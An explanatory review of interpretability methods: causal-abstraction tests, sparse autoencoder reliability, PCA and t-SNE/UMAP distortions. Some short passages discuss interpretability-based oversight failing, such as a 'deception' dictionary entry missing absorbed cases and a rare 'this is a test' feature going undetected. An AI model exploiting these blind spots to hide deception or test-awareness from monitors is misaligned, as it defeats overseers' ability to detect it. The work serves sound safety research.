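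Wu and colleagues also criticize the GPT-2 result because the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. A model can lose half its preference for the right name without changing its answer, for example when that name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, and argue that a consistent shift of nearly half matters because several components usually contribute to the same task. Wu and colleagues also object to a second experiment, on factual recall, because each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and never tested on others.

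The two groups agree on a good deal. Wu and colleagues' search gave 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues accept that nobody has a definition of the "true" explanation, and that rotating the units in the toy network turns the misleading direction into the faithful one. They advise searching in the residual stream, where no earlier component at that position can bypass the patch, and checking more than the final output. The neuron experiments by Arora and colleagues are less exposed to this problem, because rescaling an active neuron changes a contribution the network was already making.

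### Many explanations for one network

Better tests might still single out one correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether existing ones do, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. We can build XOR from simpler logic gates in several ways, including these:

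(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

These are different algorithms. When both inputs are 1, the intermediate steps in the first ("A or B" and "A and B") are both true, while those in the second are both false. An explanation of the network should identify which algorithm it runs and where.

The researchers tested every possible subset of the network and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates that matched the activations, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. To pass their causal test, swapping activations between inputs always had to have the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect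 matches, including some for each algorithm.

These counts somewhat exaggerate the conflict. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but both could be true if the network implements that algorithm twice. Two different algorithms that both pass the causal test are harder to reconcile.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, which is mildly encouraging for language models because they learn many tasks. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

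The causal test needs a map that translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, and most work uses linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows more generally that if we allow any map at all, the test can't rule out any algorithm, because some map will fit each one to the network. As long as different inputs give different activations, a powerful enough map can identify the input, calculate the algorithm's intermediate step itself, and pick an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires. With nonlinear maps, the researchers reached over 80 percent accuracy on networks with random weights.

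Avoiding this problem requires an assumption about how networks encode information, usually that they encode it linearly. A linear map can do little calculation of its own, so a good fit is evidence about the network. But the test then assumes the linear claim, which defenders of readable features also want to establish. If some features lie on curves, as Olah allows, a linear map with too few dimensions may also miss them.

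Linearity makes the test informative, but more than one algorithm may still pass it, so a unique answer needs further constraints. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify any component it leaves out, though they doubt that uniqueness is always achievable. Sparse autoencoders raise a similar worry if two training runs on the same activations produce different dictionaries.

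The best reply is that we may not need a unique explanation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. If two explanations of a network both predict what happens when we intervene, we can use either to steer it. This is persuasive when the explanations agree everywhere, as the two formulations do. But researchers can test a language model on only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and two explanations that agree on those may disagree about the case that matters, such as whether the model represents a new situation as a test.

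### Networks with the same outputs

Networks that behave the same don't necessarily have the same internals either. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues compared small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. Running it on every pixel shows everything it can do, and each hidden neuron's activations also form a picture.

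Their main example is a network that draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they liked and the software mutated the networks that drew them to produce new ones, with no fixed target. The researchers then trained a network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, the usual training method. The two networks' pictures look identical. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network shows no symmetry until its output layer, and its neurons form a disorganised patchwork.

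The researchers then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, and the result generally still looked like a skull. In the trained network, every weight they varied produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because it stores one regularity, such as symmetry, in separate pieces, and entangled because changing one feature also changes others that should be independent.

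One objection is that features could be directions that cut across neurons, which would make individual neurons the wrong place to look. Kumar and colleagues tried other directions using principal component analysis (PCA), which picks out those with the most variation, and still found disorder. But PCA never returns more directions than there are dimensions, so it could not have separated features in superposition. In a stronger check, they changed many weights at once in random directions, which doesn't depend on any choice of axes, and only the evolved network kept producing meaningful variations.

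This result is in some tension with the argument about XOR. The result relies on researchers being able to tell two internal organisations apart, so it supports the idea that a network contains something definite to find. It does undermine the inference that a well-behaved network is tidily organised inside.

The evidence that large language models are fractured is much weaker. Kumar and colleagues point to GPT-3, a 2020 model. It answered 9 in all three trials when asked to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but 10 in all three when asked to add up 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They take this to show that it used different mechanisms for different objects, but a single shared mechanism that handles some words badly could make the same mistake. They also say that such errors may disappear in larger models while the fracture remains, so fewer errors would not count against their hypothesis.

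Only evidence from inside language models could settle whether their representations are fractured, and so far that evidence is mixed. Claude 3 Sonnet has features that respond to the same concept in several languages and in images, which suggests that the model reuses its concepts. The separate truth directions for positive and negated statements suggest some fracture. There is also reason to expect less fracture in language models than in a network that learns one picture, because a language model has to cover a wide range of subjects with limited capacity and so gains more from reusing its parts. Where representations are fractured, a reading can be correct but incomplete. For example, a probe trained on the counting of bricks could be right about bricks but miss a separate mechanism for counting apples.

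## Whether sparse autoencoders find the features a model uses

The dictionaries that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn are a good test of the two views, because the views predict different results.

| Test | If SAEs find the model's features | If a dictionary is one of many possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data with known features | The SAE recovers them | The SAE rebuilds the data without recovering them |
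| Training again from a new random start | The same features appear | Different features appear |
| Rewording the input | Features stay active | Features drop out |
| Comparison with partly random SAEs | The trained SAE does much better | The scores are similar |

The middle column depends on two claims, that the features exist and that SAEs can find them. A bad result could mean that either claim is false.

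### Data with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from known features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the features, and made each activation by summing about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs on these activations, giving each the right dictionary size and number of active entries.

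The designs differ mainly in how they keep most entries inactive. TopK keeps the k strongest entries on every input. BatchTopK keeps the strongest across a whole batch, so some inputs get more entries than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry. Matryoshka trains a series of nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the input without the larger ones.

A feature counted as recovered if some dictionary entry had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. In the simplest setting, where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the 3,200 features, BatchTopK recovered 3, and the other two designs also recovered almost none. Yet BatchTopK and those two designs reconstructed the data fairly well. Their fraction of variance explained (FVE) was about 0.67, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect.

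In a more realistic setting, the most common features were up to 20,000 times as common as the rarest. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three methods recovered 7 to 9 percent, with an FVE of about 0.71. All four tended to find the most common features and miss the rare ones.

The artificial task is easier than the real one in that its features occur independently of one another. When Korznikov and colleagues used another benchmark, with correlated features, TopK again did best. But the artificial task may be harder in that it has one active feature for every five dimensions, whereas the SAEs they trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B used at most one active entry for every seven, and usually far fewer.

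### How a wrong dictionary can rebuild the data

A rough calculation shows how reconstruction can succeed when recovery fails. Take one activation and 3,200 random directions that have nothing to do with the true features. In 100 dimensions, the 20 directions closest to the activation will have an average cosine similarity c of about 0.28 with it, purely by chance. One of them accounts for c², or 8 percent, of the activation's squared length. If we add up all 20, their components along the activation build up while the rest largely cancels out. The share they account for is then

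20c² / (20c² + 1 − c²) = 1.57 / 2.49 = 0.63

This is not far below the 0.67 that the failed dictionaries reached. So an SAE can remove most of its reconstruction error by choosing well from a nearly arbitrary dictionary.

Something like this may happen on real activations too. In one run on Gemma, FVE had reached 0.80 after 5 percent of training, although most dictionary directions had moved little from their random starting points, and it was 0.86 at the end. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the SAE mainly learns which directions to select, but they don't claim to have confirmed this.

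### Partly random dictionaries on real models

The second half of the study compared SAEs trained normally on Gemma with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions stay random, and the SAE learns only when to use them.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine what each entry responds to stay random, and the SAE learns thresholds and directions.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

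One test, single-entry probing, finds the dictionary entry that best separates, for example, positive from negative reviews, and measures how accurately that entry classifies new reviews. Guessing would score 0.5. Another, causal editing, copies the strengths of some entries from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The table shows results for BatchTopK with 160 active entries.

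| Version | FVE | Single-entry probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A language model used automatically generated descriptions of the entries to predict where they would fire. Its accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

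Trained SAEs beat the baselines in most comparisons on each measure, so Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines "match" them is too strong. Across 30 comparisons on two models, the trained SAE had significantly better FVE in all 30, better probing in 21 and better causal editing in 20, even with only three training runs of each version. The match on causal editing also depends on the soft-frozen baseline, whose directions are not fully random. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with something it has learned, compared with about 0.02 for two typical random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. When the directions were completely random, the causal editing score fell to 0.55, so learned directions seem to matter for changing the model's behaviour.

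The probing and description scores are more worrying because they barely differ between learned and random dictionaries. With 73,728 entries, some entry will match almost any concept by chance, so a clear description or a good probing score is weak evidence that an entry is one of the model's own features.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found a similar problem when they randomised the language model instead of the dictionary. SAEs trained on transformers with random weights still produced entries with plausible automatic descriptions. A random network's activations depend on the words it receives, so an entry can reliably respond to particular words. Its description may then be true of the text but unrelated to anything a trained model computes.

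### Agreement between training runs

A feature that belongs to the model should turn up again when a researcher retrains the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the learned features of two SAEs to make the total similarity as high as possible. A learned feature counted as shared if it got the same partner using encoder vectors as using decoder vectors, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

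On the small model Pythia 160M, the two dictionaries shared 42 percent of about 32,000 entries. On Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 entries, they shared 30 percent. Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched entries only slowly. Among nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35 percent of the entries in each appeared in none of the others. Some of these had good descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, so a single run misses interpretable features that another run finds.

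Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found higher agreement between runs when they trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. On average, a dictionary entry reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. About half of the entries were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in 5 percent or fewer. Agreement was higher partly because they compared only decoder vectors and used dictionaries of 16,384 entries; Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agree less.

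The unstable entries also had less effect on the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones, to make up for how rarely the unstable ones fire, and the predictions still worsened much less than when they removed the stable ones. Unstable entries tended to respond to surface details. Their descriptions mentioned substrings 39 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for stable entries.

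Unstable entries rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered much the same subspace in every run. To show how this can happen, the researchers built an artificial example in 32 dimensions, with 80 features in random directions and another 20 in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but the features they found in the plane had only about a 25 percent chance of reappearing. Days of the week arranged on a circle could behave the same way, since different runs could all find the circle's plane but divide it into different directions. If this explains most of the disagreement, each view is partly right, because the subspace belongs to the model and its division into single features depends on the training run. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

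Longer training reduces the instability but doesn't eliminate it. In their main set-up, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule. For BatchTopK on Gemma, the share of matching entries rose from 2 percent at 5 million tokens to 17 percent at 25 million and 29 percent at 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference much earlier. A researcher who stopped training when reconstruction levelled off would have a dictionary that reconstructs about as well as the reference but consists mostly of different entries.

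Agreement between runs does not prove that the features are right, since every run could make the same mistake. PCA gives the same directions every time on the same data, but it cannot separate features in superposition. Older SAEs that use a sparsity penalty agree with each other far more than TopK SAEs, but they reconstruct less well. Still, agreement is better than automatic descriptions at distinguishing a trained model from one with random weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2, descriptions could still score well, but most of the dictionary entries that were stable across runs disappeared.

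### Splitting and absorption

Changing a dictionary's size changes its entries in a more systematic way. In feature splitting, one entry in a small dictionary becomes several narrower entries in a larger one. In feature absorption, a narrow entry activates in place of a broad one on some of the inputs the broad one should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied both using the first letters of words.

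Suppose a dictionary has one entry for "starts with L" and another for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but sometimes only the second is, because the sparsity penalty favors merging them. If the model represents the word as the sum of an "L" direction and a "lion" direction, each of length 1 and at right angles, the penalty for using two separate entries is 2λ. A single entry pointing along the sum reconstructs the activation equally well at a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. In a TopK SAE, merging frees one of the k places for another entry. Merging doesn't make reconstruction worse on other inputs, because "lion" never occurs without its L.

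The "starts with L" entry can then look perfect to a researcher who reads only the passages where it fires, because its errors are in passages where it should fire but doesn't. If a narrower entry had absorbed one common kind of deception, someone using a "deception" entry as an alarm could miss it. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries, so making a dictionary larger to find rarer features can make its broad features less reliable.

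Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic about scale in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few features from a fixed list, and prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary too small for the whole list will recover the most common features first. The reason is similar to why a person with a tiny vocabulary would have separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk", even if they often saw the two together. If they coined the word "sidewalktree" instead, they would need another word meaning "no sidewalk" to describe a tree on its own, which is less efficient.

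The theory predicts that larger dictionaries will keep the features of smaller ones and add rarer features, and that a broad feature lost to splitting will return once the dictionary is large enough. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In dictionaries with about 4,000 entries, about 70 percent of the entries had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. In some hierarchies, a broad feature faded and then returned.

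This is good evidence that dictionaries can converge, though embedding models may differ from models that generate text. The theory also fits the harder artificial test, in which SAEs found the most common features first. The theory does not explain the simple test, in which three designs failed despite having the right size and sparsity. The proof covers only dictionaries whose reconstruction error is close to the lowest possible, and the error of those three was much higher. The features may therefore be recoverable in principle, even though current training often fails to recover them.

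### Features that vanish when the wording changes

If a feature represents a meaning, it should stay active when someone expresses that meaning in other words. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested TopK SAEs on GPT-2 by measuring how often a feature active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. Features active on at least half of inputs nearly always did. Rare features, active on 0.5 to 5 percent of inputs, stayed active 65 percent of the time in a small dictionary and 58 percent of the time in a larger one with more active entries.

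The researchers varied the dictionary size and k separately to find the cause. Dictionary size made little difference. Raising k from 32 to 128 cut the average survival rate of rare features from 65 to 50 percent, even though reconstruction improved. With a larger k, the last few places go to entries with almost equal strengths, and a small change in the activation can reorder them. One feature held the last of the 128 places by a margin of 0.022. After a paraphrase that kept the meaning, it dropped to rank 155 and became inactive.

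Some of these losses may be correct, because a feature for a word should switch off when that word is gone. But features closest to the cutoff vanished 94 percent of the time, while those farthest from it vanished 0.6 percent of the time. This suggests that many features vanish because of the selection rule, and that the model's own activation may have changed very little.

Huang and colleagues tried to fix this with a training penalty that applies when a feature active on the original text doesn't stay clearly ahead of its nearest competitors on the paraphrase. On new texts, the penalty raised the survival rate of rare features from 47 to 56 percent in GPT-2. It added less than 2 percentage points in Qwen2.5 1.5B and made no clear difference in Gemma 2 9B. Qwen's rare features already survived 93 percent of the time, even though features near the cutoff had similar activations on most inputs,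 so close activations at the cutoff don't always make features unreliable.

Changing a model can make an SAE's readings of its features less accurate. Companies often store a model's weights at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, rounded the weights of Gemma 2 2B to 6 bits and read its activations with the same SAE. Only 51 percent of active features kept a correlation above 0.9 with their original activations. The rest had correlations between 0.5 and 0.9. The model's prediction error barely changed, and by one measure it improved. An audit of the original model's features may therefore not apply to the version people use.

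### Usefulness on practical tasks

If SAEs found a model's own concepts, they should help with practical tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that SAEs did not help detect harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training examples. Ordinary linear probes did better and needed little compute, and the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority. This was a fair test of one common hope for SAEs, because a probe can rely on accidental patterns in its training examples, and an SAE feature for the model's own concept of harmful intent should have carried over to new prompts at least as well.

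Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. SAEs at first looked useful for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results. A post about the work, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, reports that promising gains repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough alternative.

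Kantamneni and Engels also cite positive results from earlier work, in which SAE features helped remove bias from classifiers, find undesirable features in a model of human preferences, and stop a model from writing a certain kind of code when labelled data was scarce. They note that each study examined a single example and that the comparison methods varied in rigour.

Most of the negative results come from tasks where the researcher already knows what to look for and has labelled examples. Probes are designed for such tasks. SAEs have a clearer use when nobody knows what to look for, because reading through a dictionary can suggest a feature that no one would have thought to label. The researcher can then test that suggestion with, for example, a probe or an intervention. A dictionary can be useful for this even if it is incomplete and differs between runs.

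### Repairs and certificates

Several of the problems have partial remedies. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled entries from many training runs, kept those most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It was much more stable than an ordinary SAE and reconstructed activations nearly as well, but the method requires training many SAEs to get one. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three frozen baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each measure. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a case for abandoning them.

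Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal propose a mathematical certificate instead. They replace the activation at one layer with its SAE reconstruction and let the rest of the model run as usual. Apart from margins for sampling error, the certificate rests on the inequality

R(M) ≤ R(h) + ε + Δη

R(M) is the original model's average prediction loss. R(h) is the loss when the reconstruction uses only a fixed pool of entries, chosen from earlier data. ε is the average change in loss that reconstruction causes, and η is how often a new input needs an entry outside the pool. Δ is the largest difference in loss a single input could produce. If every term on the right is small, the reconstructions preserve most of what the model needs to predict text.

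The certificate counts as informative if the total is lower than the loss from guessing every token with equal probability. SAEs for GPT-2 small, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B all passed, but this test is easy to pass. A nearly random dictionary might pass too, since the soft-frozen SAEs preserved Gemma's predictions about as well as a fully trained SAE of the older ReLU design. The certificate covers only prediction, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal explicitly say that it does not cover what individual features mean.

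### Whether the failures count against features

The artificial data shows that features can exist even when an SAE fails to find them. Every activation in that data was built as a sum of features, yet three of the four designs missed nearly all of them. The success of linear probes supports the same conclusion. If a probe can detect harmful intent along a single direction, the activation contains that information even if no dictionary entry isolates it. The evidence from circuits of neurons doesn't depend on dictionaries.

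However, the failures weaken the case for features, because much of it rested on how clear dictionary entries looked, and nearly random dictionaries and untrained networks also produce entries that look clear. Evidence from interventions is stronger, since completely random directions were noticeably worse for editing Gemma's answers. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations but should not be treated as a complete list of the features a model uses.

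That conclusion matters most for rare features. Common features did best in the artificial data and under paraphrase, and were more likely to reappear between runs. A state such as "this is a test" may be rare in ordinary text, which would make it the kind of feature a single dictionary is most likely to miss or represent unreliably.

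## What is lost when activations are reduced to fewer dimensions

Many studies reduce an activation from thousands of numbers to two, ten or a hundred to make plotting or further analysis practical. Every such reduction discards part of the activation, and the network may have been using that part.

### Principal component analysis

PCA is the most common method. It starts from a collection of activations and has three steps:

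1. Compute the mean activation μ and subtract it from every activation.
2. Find the direction v₁ along which the centred activations vary most. Then find v₂, the direction of greatest variance at right angles to v₁, and continue in the same way. These directions are the principal components.
3. Keep the first k components and replace each activation a with

â = μ + ((a − μ) · v₁)v₁ + … + ((a − μ) · vₖ)vₖ

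The reduction discards a − â, the part of the activation along the directions that are not kept. Two activations that differ only in that part become identical. As de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) explain in their review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, no other linear reduction to k dimensions keeps more of the variance or has a smaller reconstruction error.

Suppose a network's state has two independent coordinates. One is the topic of a text, with variance 99. The other is a yes/no flag that is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the rest, so its variance is 1. The network answers "yes" when the flag is positive and ignores the topic. The first principal component is the topic axis, and keeping only that axis preserves 99 percent of the variance. But this sets the flag to 0 for every input, so the reduced state gives no information about the answer. Keeping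 only the second component would preserve 1 percent of the variance but would be enough to predict every answer.

Variance measures how large a signal is, and a network can use a small signal as easily as a large one. If this network stored the flag as ±10 and the next layer read it with a tenth of the weight, every answer would stay the same. But the flag's variance would be 100, so PCA would keep the flag and discard the topic. PCA doesn't take into account the weights that read the activations.

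### Small signals that networks use

Trained networks also store some of the information they use in small signals. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute two properties of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard property was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks computed both perfectly on new examples.

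The researchers then examined the last layer before the output, where the network only has to read off two yes/no answers. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that discusses the implications for neuroscience, reports that the easy property explained over 50 percent of the variance there and the hard one only about 5 percent. When the researchers kept only the top two principal components, a network still got the easy property right every time but did no better than chance on the hard one. Its accuracy on the hard property improved only when they kept at least four components. In networks that had to learn more easy properties, the hard one moved to even later components.

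The network made more use of the hard property than its small share of the variance would suggest. When Lampinen and colleagues added or subtracted the direction for one property, they could flip the network's answers about that property without changing its answers about the other. Flipping answers about the hard property took a smaller change.

Part of the gap in variance between easy and hard properties comes from the order of learning. Networks learn easy properties first, and training on the hard property first narrowed the gap. A network can also compute a complex property, such as XOR, in several ways, and mixing them spreads the variance over more directions. When the researchers trained the hard property first and counted the variance from every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared. Properties present in 10 percent of the examples also took up less variance than equally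 difficult ones present in 50 percent, although the networks learned both perfectly.

The bias sometimes favours the more complex feature. In one experiment with ResNets, a common type of image classifier, an object's shape accounted for more of the variance in the activations than its colour did, although the models learned colour more easily. Researchers therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that the low-variance components hold the complex features.

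These were small networks on artificial tasks, but *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports a similar case in a language model fine-tuned on two datasets in turn. A linear probe on the activations could identify which dataset a test item belonged to, even though the two groups overlapped completely on a plot of the first two principal components.

### When one direction dominates

Another problem in language models is that a single direction can account for most of the variance. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, a study of model compression, Salfati (2026) projected activations in the middle blocks of GPT-2 onto their top principal components and measured perplexity. A perplexity of 47 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 47 equally likely tokens.

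| Dimensions kept | Variance kept (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95 | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99 | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9 | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100 | 47 |

Even when the projections kept 99.9 percent of the variance, perplexity was three times its normal value. Salfati proposes that a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to it, and finds that sensitivity is about the same in every direction. Importance would then be roughly proportional to variance, and the projections should have raised perplexity much less.

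*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) better explains why so few directions hold so much variance. Language models produce enormous values in a few coordinates at a few positions, often at the first token. These values depend little on the text, and they cause later attention heads to attend to those positions. In the middle layers of ten models, they put between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance along the first principal component, with 97 percent in GPT-2. Reducing GPT-2's activations to keep that component and 99 percent of the total variance therefore loses a third of the variance outside that component. The first component still matters, since removing the weights that create these values can badly damage a model, but it reveals little about the content of a particular text.

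The same problem affects the fraction of variance explained as a score for SAEs, and for written descriptions of activations. If w is the first component's share of the variance and the reconstruction of that component is nearly perfect, then

unexplained share outside the first component ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

For GPT-2, measuring error against only the variance outside the first component multiplies the reported error by about 33. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen 2.5 7B that explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the first component. In some models, leaving out the first token greatly reduces the first component's share of the variance. The share fell from 97 to 3 percent in Llama 3.1 8B but was still 99.7 percent in Qwen.

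The dominant direction also accounts for some of the disagreement between training runs. Many different sets of dictionary entries can add up to the same strong direction, and each run learns a different one. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 entries whose removal most harmed predictions had no match in another run. Among 50 entries chosen at random, about 27 had no match. Delisle and Tan then removed the first component before training and added it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, between 73 and 99.5 percent of the top 50 entries then had a match. Across whole dictionaries the rate was only 44 to 68 percent, so most of the instability has other causes.

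### Two-dimensional maps

To plot activations, researchers often use t-SNE or UMAP, which try to keep each point close to its original neighbours. t-SNE first turns the distance d between points i and j into a weight that says how strongly j counts as a neighbour of i:

p(j | i) = exp(−d² / 2σ²) / (sum of the same expression over all points other than i)

The algorithm sets the scale σ separately for each point, so that every point has roughly the number of neighbours the researcher chose. It then moves the points around the map until a similar set of weights, calculated from their positions there, matches the originals as closely as possible.

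A t-SNE map can exaggerate the gaps between clusters. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows this using the fact that adding a constant C to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. The top and bottom of the fraction t-SNE uses to calculate similarity both gain the factor exp(−C / 2σ²), which cancels. Suppose points in the same group are 1 apart and points in different groups are 10 apart. Adding 10,000 to the squared distances changes these distances to about 100.0 and 100.5. The groups are now barely distinguishable, but t-SNE can draw exactly the same two separate clusters. The paper also shows the opposite error, in which adding a single point to a high-dimensional dataset makes two real clusters merge on the map.

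The best-known measurements of this distortion come from biology, where researchers use these maps to plot the activity of thousands of genes in single cells. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after the reduction. The average Jaccard distance between the two sets was above 0.7, where 0 means the sets are identical and 1 means they have nothing in common. At 0.7, a cell keeps about 14 of its 30 neighbours. The map's ranking of cell types by distance had a correlation of at most 0.4 with the original ranking. Within groups of cells, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest grew by a factor of 4 to 200.

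Better software can't remove all of this distortion. Chari and Pachter cite a mathematical result that, in the worst case, keeping all distances among 10,000 cells accurate to within 20 percent takes at least 1,842 dimensions, though data with a simple structure can need far fewer. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) proves that in many cases no map with a fixed number of dimensions can preserve neighbourhoods as the dataset grows.

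Chari and Pachter also arranged the cells in the shape of an elephant, and found that this arrangement preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced this result but objected that t-SNE and UMAP aren't meant to preserve distances. On t-SNE and UMAP maps, a cell's neighbours were of the same type over 90 percent of the time, compared with under 62 percent for the elephant and for two-dimensional PCA. The t-SNE and UMAP maps kept fewer than 40 percent of the original nearest neighbours, but the new neighbours were usually similar cells. The cell types came from clustering, which could have favoured t-SNE and UMAP, but simulated data with known types gave the same result.

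Both sides agree that the maps distort distances and that researchers should not use them for measurements. Lause and colleagues, like de Bodt and colleagues, defend them as a way to find hypotheses to test in the original space. This seems right, because a map can reveal a group that nobody would have looked for. A map is much weaker evidence that two groups are far apart, or that a property is absent. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, the hard property was difficult to find on t-SNE maps too when the network contained enough easy properties.

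Researchers sometimes score how well a map preserves neighbourhoods. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) plotted a language model's activations during arithmetic and found clusters for digits, with finer strands inside them related to carrying. The first two principal components held only 18 percent of the variance and showed the clusters but not the strands. UMAP and t-SNE showed both and scored above 0.99 for "trustworthiness", which measures whether neighbours on the map were also close in the original space. These scores are good evidence that neighbours on the map are real neighbours, but they don't show that the gaps between clusters are real. Trustworthiness depends only on the order of distances, so adding the same amount to every distance in the original space wouldn't change it. The same t-SNE map would therefore get the same score even if the original clusters were barely separate.

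### When a few dimensions are enough

Some low-dimensional structure is real, and an intervention can confirm it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires keeping track of how many characters are already on the line. The researchers averaged the activations at each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components captured 95 percent of the variance, and the averages formed a twisting curve.

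Averaging removes most of the variation unrelated to the count, so the 95 percent measures how much of the difference between counts the six dimensions capture, not how much of a whole activation. The interventions are stronger evidence. When the researchers erased the top components, the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also took a prompt with 42 characters on the current line and, within the six dimensions, replaced the average for 42 with the average for another count. This changed whether the model broke the line. They warn that other features may share a subspace found by PCA, though they think this is less likely here because the count is active almost everywhere.

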